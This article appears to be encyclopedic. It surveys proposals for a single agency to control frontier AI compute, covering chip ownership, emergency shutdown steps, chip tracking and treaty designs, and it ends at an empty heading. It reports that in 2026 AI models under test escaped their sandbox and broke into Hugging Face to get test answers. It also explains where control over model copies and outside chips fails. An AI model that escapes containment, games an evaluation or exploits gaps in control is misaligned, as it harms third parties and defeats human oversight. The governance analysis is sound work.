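# Placing advanced AI computing power under one agency: control, emergency powers and international supervision

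## Computing power and the idea of one agency controlling it

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A few companies own most of it, and most of it is in the United States. Some proposals would give a single agency control of the compute behind frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The agency could also act immediately, outside the normal procedure, if a dangerous model appeared. The idea comes from American plans for atomic energy after the Second World War. It became urgent in 2026, after AI models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations.

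### Training, running and the case for controlling chips

AI developers work with three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute to an engine and data to its fuel, while the algorithms determine what the engine does. AI chips suit this work because they carry out many multiplications at once. To train a frontier model, a developer links thousands of these chips into one cluster. The largest known cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed as much power as 250,000 households.

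To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of text, code or images through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the model, called inference, means loading the resulting file of weights onto chips and giving the model a user's request. A single answer takes little compute, but a developer with many users runs many copies at once. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models and the other half to research and development, which includes training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. A year earlier, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

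Controlling the training of AI models and controlling their operation pose different problems. An agency that halts a training run prevents a new model from being created, but existing models can still run. To stop an existing model, the agency must reach every place where a copy runs. That may be impossible if the developer has published the weights for download. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, notes that producers of such models cannot monitor their use or intervene against misuse.

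Chips are still the easiest input to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a file of weights, but a chip can only be in one place, and its supplier can refuse to sell it. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Unlike ideas, compute can also be measured. Colossus could perform at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the precision common in training. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the owner could put at most about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations into a training run each day, and fewer in practice, because chips rarely work at full speed. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their type and how long they ran can therefore calculate an upper limit on the size of any model the owner trained.

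Sastry and colleagues also count the narrow supply chain among these advantages. The UN panel names three companies that each hold at least 80 per cent of the world market for their step: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for making leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. A government with influence over one of them can affect supply everywhere.

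Sastry and colleagues list several limits to this case. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a fixed cap on compute restricts capability less over time. Some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. Strict controls also give owners a reason to hide or divert chips.

### Who holds the compute

Press articles commonly put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15. Nicolas Miailhe's *AI race needs a brake pedal*, in The Korea Times, gives these figures and adds about 5 per cent for the European Union. The figures come from a dataset by Pilz and colleagues, who gathered public information on some 500 AI supercomputers and added up their performance by country as of March 2025. Articles that repeat the figures tend to omit the researchers' qualifications. The dataset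 covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and it records where a machine is located, which may not be where its owner or users are. The UN panel partly kept these qualifications by applying the figure only to the 500 largest known clusters.

Pilz and colleagues regard the country shares as robust because they checked them against other data, but the ratio of American to Chinese computing power depends on how it is measured. The shares of 75 and 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one, are for 16-bit arithmetic. When they counted each chip at the lowest precision it supports, the American machines came to 850,000 H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip) and the Chinese ones to 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound, since so little about Chinese computing infrastructure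 is public.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer figures based on a different method, which uses customs records and data on domestic production. It estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. It also estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025. The upper end of that range is more than five times the lower, and the middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute.

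Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

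| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location | about 75% | about 15% | March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI compute since 2022, by country where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by owner | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% (all companies) | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rest serves other cloud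 customers and products such as search and advertising. An agency that controlled only these developers' share would leave out most of the world's AI chips, and some owners of those chips could use them for training.

Growing private ownership and the rapid increase in computing power make the task harder. Governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2019, but companies owned about 80 per cent by 2025, so a public agency would have to buy, rent or commandeer privately owned machines. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, an agency that acquired every AI chip today and then bought nothing more would hold about a sixth of the total in two years.

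### Three separate questions

Discussions of a single agency often treat three questions as one: who controls the machines, who may act in an emergency, and whom the controlling body answers to. Suppose that ten countries buy a large cluster, build it in Norway and hire one operator to run it. This settles who controls the machines, but the countries must still decide whether the operator's duty officer, the Norwegian government or a majority of the ten may order a model switched off in an emergency. Whichever they choose, the operator could answer for its conduct to the Norwegian courts, to a council of the ten or only to its own board.

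The countries could also start by agreeing on an emergency power, without pooling any chips. In June 2026 a US order took two AI models offline, which did not require creating a compute agency.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, makes similar distinctions, sorting proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. It treats joint research, emergency response and the enforcement of restrictions as separate models, each with its own precedents, but leaves open whether one body should combine several functions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

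### From the atomic authority to AI

The best-known early plan of this kind concerned uranium. In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report argued that inspectors could not reliably police atomic plants in national hands, since much of the work towards a power station is also work towards a bomb. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the uranium supply and the dangerous plants, and license only the safer activities to others.

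Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first, and it would not give up its veto. The plan never took effect. Because it combined ownership, enforcement and accountability in one package, the dispute over enforcement and the order of disarmament also ended the ownership scheme. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a much narrower role, with inspectors who check nuclear material that others own.

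Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford on its own to build accelerators to rival the American ones. They shared the cost, gave each member state a vote in the governing council and kept the laboratory out of military work. CERN was not created in response to a danger. Its members could keep their national laboratories, and it has no authority over physics done elsewhere.

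By 2023 researchers and politicians were applying both precedents to AI, and *International AI Institutions* reviews forty-nine proposals for new bodies. Although both precedents involve shared machines, they require very different things from the countries that hold the most. Miailhe uses "CERN for AI" to describe a scheme in which middle powers combine computing budgets and expertise to gain leverage. Such a pool could start without any chips contributed by the United States or China. An authority modelled on the 1946 precedent would achieve little without those countries' chips, because its purpose is to leave no dangerous plant outside its control.

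### The break-ins of 2026

For a July 2026 test of how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI reduced their tendency to refuse. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) called it an unprecedented cyber incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced that an AI agent was responsible before it knew which model the agent ran on. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents by September.

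All three questions had answers in the Hugging Face case, though no legislature or treaty had settled them. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing power, so cloud companies own most of the machines it uses. OpenAI itself made the emergency decision to deactivate the unreleased prototype involved and restrict researchers' access to it. The company brought in two outside research groups to assess the models' behaviour, but it planned to take the results of its review to its own safety bodies. An agency in charge of the cluster could have set the conditions of the test and would have known at once whose model was running. Being in charge would not in itself have led the agency to find the unknown software flaw through which the models got out.

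On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards. The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison fits because none of these functions requires the institution to own chips, and convening states is a weaker power than stopping a model.

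Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. After the UN Security Council discussed AI, a former OECD official wrote in IPS Journal that nobody had yet said who is in charge if something goes wrong. The call had the support of 22 political leaders at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa. The United States and China, where Epoch AI estimates about four fifths of the AI compute since 2022 has ended up, did not sign.

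## What control of pooled computing power lets an agency do

Plans for pooled compute, which put computing power from several owners or countries under common control, go further than Stubb and Støre's call, some much further than others. An agency could keep a register of chips, require permission for large training runs, allocate computing time, switch machines off or own them outright. A register mainly helps the agency find chips, and the agency needs one of the stronger powers to stop anyone from using them. Even an agency that owned the pooled machines would not control chips outside the pool or copies of models already running elsewhere.

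### Five degrees of control

| Degree of control | What the agency must know | What it can order | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Each chip's identity, owner and location | Reports of sales and moves, inspections | Any use of a registered chip |
| Permission for large training runs | The size, purpose and safeguards of each planned run | Refusal, delay or changes | Runs below the threshold, secret runs, use of existing models |
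| Allocation of computing time | Who wants time, for what, and how much they use | More time for some users and less for others | Misuse of time it has granted |
| Switching machines off | Which machines run a model, and what else runs on them | An immediate halt on those machines | Copies on other machines |
| Ownership | How to run a data centre, and what its tenants do there | Whatever an owner may tell staff and tenants | Anything on machines it does not own |

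A register of chips would resemble a register of vehicles. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique number, recording each change of custody and carrying out random audits. Without such records, it is hard to count a country's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on what Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the article considers the figure very unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten. The main obstacles were smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. A register could reveal that a chip had gone missing, but it would capture remote use only if it recorded renters as well as owners.

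Belfield's scheme would first require developers to tell the government about planned frontier training runs. It would later require them to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do, and might eventually require approval before a run starts. The scheme applies only to runs above a set number of operations. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers and regulators often discover these only after training, whereas a developer can calculate the number of operations in advance. Only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so there would be few applications. A government could enforce the scheme by blocking large chip purchases by any company that stayed out.

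An agency that controls computing time could influence what developers build without banning anything. Sastry and colleagues list several uses for this power, including speeding up beneficial projects, widening access across and within countries, and changing the overall pace of AI development. But a developer who receives time for medical research could use it to train a model for another purpose. To detect this, the agency would have to monitor the work itself, which could expose personal data and trade secrets.

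Owning data centres may give an agency less control than it seems to. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). xAI still owns the machines, but Anthropic chooses what to run on them. An agency that bought data centres and rented them to developers would be in the same position as xAI unless its contracts reserved the right to inspect and interrupt the work.

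### How large a training run the machines allow

An agency can estimate the size of a training run with one formula:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use × seconds

Take 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose that they do useful work 40 per cent of the time for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

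100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers, but neither requires them to get permission to train a model. A US executive order also used the 10²⁶ threshold when Belfield wrote, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

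The example run is 31 times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and three times the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. The cluster would pass the first on its third day and the second after 29 days. A developer that trained for the full 90 days could reach the European threshold with about 3,200 chips and the Californian one with about 32,000. A regulator who enforces the European threshold therefore has to watch much smaller clusters.

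The result also depends on the numerical precision the developer chooses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed for 8-bit operations as 1,979 trillion per second, about twice the figure in the example. At that speed, the same cluster would complete 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and how long they ran could misjudge the total by a factor of two, which matters for a run close to a threshold.

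### What stays outside the pool

If the world had 20 million such chips and 5 per cent of them stayed outside the pool, the million outside it would be enough for ten runs of this size at once. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold close to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the stock has grown since. Epoch AI put sales up to the middle of 2025 at about 12 million, and Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives about 31 million by the middle of 2026. Five per cent of that is almost 1.6 million, enough for 15 runs.

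Larger gaps are possible. If China stayed out, its computing power, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, would be enough for 28 runs. The chips smuggled into China would be enough for six, by Epoch AI's middle estimate.

To rule out a single run of this size, the agency would have to leave fewer than 100,000 chips outside its control, about 0.3 per cent of the stock in mid-2026. Nobody can count the stock that precisely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span roughly a factor of two. The agency could therefore miss enough chips for many runs while believing it held them all.

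These figures overstate the problem of scattered chips, because a developer has to bring the chips together. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw about 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but a cluster of 3,200, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, would draw only about 6 megawatts. Belfield also warns that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, would weaken any system for detecting large clusters.

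Chips outside the pool can also run existing models, and a count of operations understates their capacity to do so. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year when computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes mainly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, and Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the capacity for it but only half of the peak computing power. If the 5 per cent outside the pool consisted of Blackwell chips, it would hold about 7 per cent of the world's capacity to run agents. These capacities are calculated, and in a check with one large model, a Blackwell system reached about half the calculated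 rate.

### Stopping a model step by step

An agency that has lawfully issued a suspension order, a binding order to temporarily stop training, releasing or running a model, must first find the machines. The victim of an attack usually sees network addresses, which do not identify a model, and Hugging Face did not know at first which model it faced. An investigator has to trace the addresses to a cloud company, then to a customer's account and finally to particular machines. A register that linked chips to their current users would shorten the search.

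A model can also run under more than one operator. Microsoft and Amazon offer OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, on machines that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Microsoft uses for this might add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. An order addressed only to OpenAI could leave the copies at Microsoft and Amazon running.

The agency then has to reach someone who can carry out its order. By Epoch AI's count, contacts at the five largest owners would cover most of the world's compute, but the rest is spread across many more owners. Each operator needs staff on duty at all hours and a way to confirm that an order is genuine, because a forged one could shut down a data centre.

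To halt a training run, the operator ends the job in the software that assigns work to the chips. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so they lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. To halt a model already in use, the operator blocks new requests and ends every process that holds the weights in memory. This does not remove programs an AI agent has already started on someone else's computer. In the July incident, OpenAI could deactivate its prototype, but Hugging Face still had to secure its own systems.

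If the software no longer responds, staff can cut the network or the power. Cutting the network first is usually better, because it stops the model from reaching outside systems and keeps the contents of the machines' memory available to investigators. Cutting the power is more certain to stop the model, but it erases that memory and shuts down everything else on the same supply. If an operator refuses to cooperate, the agency needs help from the police, a court or the electricity company.

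Before anyone restarts the machines, investigators need copies of the weights, the model's instructions and outputs, and the network records. Keeping the weights preserves a dangerous model, so investigators have to store them securely. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached level three of the five on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal groups and disloyal staff.

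Other customers' work can resume once technicians have isolated the affected machines. A developer can continue a training run from a checkpoint saved before the fault, if investigators can tell when the fault arose. A model that misbehaved in use needs new tests before it returns to service, and its users have to manage without it until then.

Shutting down one model would disrupt less other work if the agency could choose its targets precisely. About half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use Google's own models. The rest supports Google DeepMind and internal products such as recommender systems, which select the content each user sees. Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements. Most of this work could continue if the agency could identify the machines that run the model. If it could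 only cut power to a building, it would stop all the work there, including services for customers with no connection to the model.

The agency's power to stop a model is limited mainly by copies, because anyone with the weights can load them onto chips the agency does not control. Downloadable models are out of its reach from the start, and they can already do serious damage on a small budget. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI's researchers gave the downloadable model GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, without human help and for about $1,000 each. The same method did not work on Chrome. A stop would still limit how many copies could run at once, because running many agents takes many chips, but an attack that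 costs $1,000 can be run on only a few.

### Checks and controls on chips in 2025 and 2026

An international chip register is still a proposal. Of the tools an agency would need, location checks have come furthest. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool to verify which chips they hold and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The data will support audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not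 disclosed any penalties for failing to comply.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025 and that roughly half were Nvidia's, so the tool covers around 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips. The customers who use it are also the least likely to be smugglers. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has confirmed it can tell which country a chip is in, but did not say whether the tool would work against smuggling.

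The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make location checks on chips compulsory. The checks could be inspections, sworn statements from companies or a signal that the chip sends when it connects to a network. The signal is the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest. One way to check a chip's reported position is to time its replies. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply reaches a server in Oslo within four milliseconds of the request cannot be more than 400 kilometres away.

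The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that the technology can work for willing customers. In November 2026 the Senate was considering including the bill in the annual defence act.

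Usage metering is less developed. Cloud companies already measure use to bill their customers, but an agency would need figures it could trust even if the company wanted to mislead it. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the customer's secrets, but the auditor would need further information to distinguish a dangerous run from an ordinary one.

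Controls built into the chips would let an agency act from a distance. Sastry and colleagues discuss limits on how many chips an owner can link together, remote enforcement through the hardware, and a system in which several parties must agree before a risky run can start. Among compute controls in general, they found some in pilot use and others still in need of basic research. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connected.

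A control that requires new hardware would not cover chips already in use. Their share of the growing stock would fall quickly, but most of the 31 million H100-equivalents from mid-2026 would still exist. The full 31 million is enough for 310 of the example runs.

### How better training wears down a fixed threshold

A legal threshold stays at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations while developers find ways to get more from each operation. Researchers who worked with Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then reach it in 90 days with 4,000 chips instead of 32,000. After three years, the run would also fall below the European threshold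 of 10²⁵. Across the plausible range, the compute needed could fall by a factor of between three and 28 over two years.

Hardware is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. Combined with the middle estimate for training methods, this would make the same capability about 14 times cheaper after two years, so many more organisations could afford it.

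Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four to five times a year, although it has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no training run had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If growth continued at Epoch AI's estimated rate, the largest runs would be 16 to 25 times bigger by September 2026, and a rule meant for a few exceptional models would apply to many ordinary ones.

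Belfield proposes raising the threshold over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. This keeps the agency's work manageable, but it exempts capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier. If those capabilities included a way to break into hospitals or power stations, they would remain just as dangerous after newer models surpassed them. An agency guarding against a fixed danger would instead have to lower the threshold and supervise more and smaller clusters every year.

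For the same reason, the computing power outside the pool would be enough to train more models, even if its share stayed at 5 per cent. In mid-2026, that share was enough for 15 of the example runs. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in a year and an equally capable model needed about a third as much compute, 5 per cent would be enough for more than 100 such models by mid-2027.

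## Designs for a single agency and how they would take decisions

Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for an agency that would control pooled compute and decide how to use it. The same questions apply to each: whose compute goes in, who owns it, who votes and with what weight, who gets the results, what outsiders may no longer do, and what the agency may do in an emergency. Most designs describe machines and security in far more detail than voting. Two set out an emergency authority, a legal power to act at once when a defined danger appears. One is a draft agreement led by the United States and China, and the other is a 2026 proposal modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community.

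### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the most centralised design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work. States would create the consortium by treaty, and it would be the only body in the world allowed to train advanced models. It would work in a single high-security facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

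Companies could keep their chips but would have to stop using them for large training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass the proposed limit in about seven hours. Each member state would require cloud companies on its territory to block larger runs. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that did not join or broke the rules. Work on specialised models, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue.

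The consortium would share the benefits among all its members. It would start with scientific and medical findings from specialised models, because passing a finding on to one more country costs almost nothing, and would share income from general-purpose models later. The research itself would stay with a smaller group for security reasons, so a state could give up its own frontier training without gaining access to the work that replaced it.

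The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and try to make safer versions of them. It would build more capable models only if these versions proved safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for new research. The plan includes no voting rule, so it is unclear whether the scientists, a majority of members or the countries that pay most would judge whether a model is safe. The consortium would also have to lower the limit of 10²⁴ operations as training methods improved, and it is equally unclear who would decide this.

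The consortium could abort a training run inside the facility if the run showed signs of danger. If a dangerous model appeared anywhere else, the country where it ran would have to act, because each member enforces the ban on its own territory.

### Partnerships that start without a ban

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. The closest to a compute agency is the Frontier AI Collaborative, whose main purpose would be to bring advanced AI to countries that commercial developers serve badly. It could build models, buy access from existing developers or pay them to adapt their products. In the last two cases, the chips would stay with their present owners. Member states and development programmes would fund it.

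The Collaborative could make access conditional on joining a system of safety rules and exclude countries likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, but it would not forbid anyone else to train models. A separate body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would check compliance. Ho and colleagues also suggest that the Collaborative use its models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, which would help in an emergency without giving the Collaborative power over anyone's machines.

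The proposal for the Collaborative does not include a voting rule, but the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, one of the bodies it takes as a model, has a clear one. The Fund's board has 20 voting seats, ten for donors, including companies and foundations, and ten for recipient countries and civil society groups. A decision needs two thirds of the votes in each group, so four members of either group can block it. With the same board, an AI partnership could not ignore the countries it was meant to serve. If the rule also applied in emergencies, the partnership would need seven votes from each group to withdraw a dangerous model.

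In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposes a more ambitious project, which he calls a "CERN for AI". A small coalition of companies and countries would pool their resources and gradually take in others. They would first design secure chips and data centres, then work on safety and agree on a plan for building more capable models. Only then would they train AI well beyond human ability and distribute smaller versions of it around the world. Security comes first because pooling the coalition's best methods before securing them would make them easier to steal. Brundage's target is level five, the highest on RAND's security scale.

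The members might set up a joint venture to share a site, its power supply and its guards, while each company keeps its own chips. Ownership could therefore remain divided for some time after the machines had moved to one place. Brundage wants the project to become the clear leader, so that it can take its time over safety without a competitor catching up. He treats how far it would replace other development, or run alongside it, as a design choice.

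Brundage also lists how the project would take decisions, large and small, among the things that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves open. The real CERN's rule of one vote per member state would leave the companies without a vote. He does describe some safeguards: everyone should know who is able to change a model's behaviour, and the project should replace its leaders if an investigation into a security failure calls for it. Nobody should be able to take a model's weights out of the data centre without a visible series of decisions involving many people. That rule suits the release of a model, but the project would need a different one for stopping a model, because every extra signature takes time.

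### An allied project under American control

Belfield also describes a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other customers would already have bought the current one. Governments, technology companies and large investors would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The data centres would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would protect them.

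The partnership would begin with a pilot project and decide every year or two whether to build a larger cluster. If it did well, it would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip companies would sell their newest products first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, leaving everyone else with the previous generation. Belfield would not ban other projects, and private developers could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage.

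Users in the participating countries could send requests to a model that stayed on the partnership's machines, or the partnership could transfer the model's weights to a licensed company or public body in each country. Local copies would respond faster and let each country adapt the model, but an agency would then have to reach every licensee to stop the model.

Belfield considers three voting rules: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes that depend partly on financial contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the United States to reject all three because they could produce deadlock or leave it in the minority. He thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and merely inform or consult the other countries. Allies would still have some influence because they could withdraw their money, their researchers or their part of the chip supply chain,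 such as ASML in the Netherlands or TSMC in Taiwan.

This arrangement would probably allow quick decisions in an emergency, since one government would take them. Allies could do little about a decision they opposed. They could threaten to withdraw, which might change a plan for next year's cluster but would not help an ally with two hours to object to a shutdown.

### Two governments, each with a veto

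Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would therefore pool control over compute without setting up a joint project to build better models. It specifies who decides more precisely than the other designs do, because it is written as a treaty text with numbered articles.

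Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals but nearly every data centre used for AI. The agreement does not transfer ownership of the chips, although Scher and colleagues note that the US government could compulsorily purchase private property to carry out the move. Owners could keep running existing models under supervision. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

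| Size of training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |

Under the design in the middle row, the United States and China would have a say over other countries' work. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model, for example, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Existing models may exceed the new limit, but developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The draft would also ban research into better training methods or require it to be monitored, since better methods would weaken the limits.

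An Executive Council governs the agreement and at first consists only of the United States and China. It can act only if both agree. It can invite other countries to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but they have no vote unless they become Council members. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, and its Director-General serves four years and can serve a second term. The Council appoints and can dismiss the Director-General, and each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

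If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General may use an emergency power to immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that members must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Article III contains both this power and the general veto, but it does not make clear whether a Council member could use the veto before the 30 days are over.

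The Technical Body can also pause one training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitors see worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the Technical Body considers it safe to continue, but the United States could use its veto to cancel a pause in an American run. A country must admit inspectors for a surprise inspection within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but that decision must be unanimous, so China could block inspections of its own sites. To compensate, both governments would run their own verification, using their intelligence services and all the information the Technical Body has.

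These pause orders cover only training. Scher and colleagues focus on training because supervising how models are used would be more intrusive, and they argue for an agreement before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. By July 2026 it was arguably too late for that, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, not trained, when they did so. Those models were probably too large for the draft's limits, so an agreement already in force might have prevented their training. If an agreement started later, many such models would already be in use.

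### A strong executive that a minority can stop

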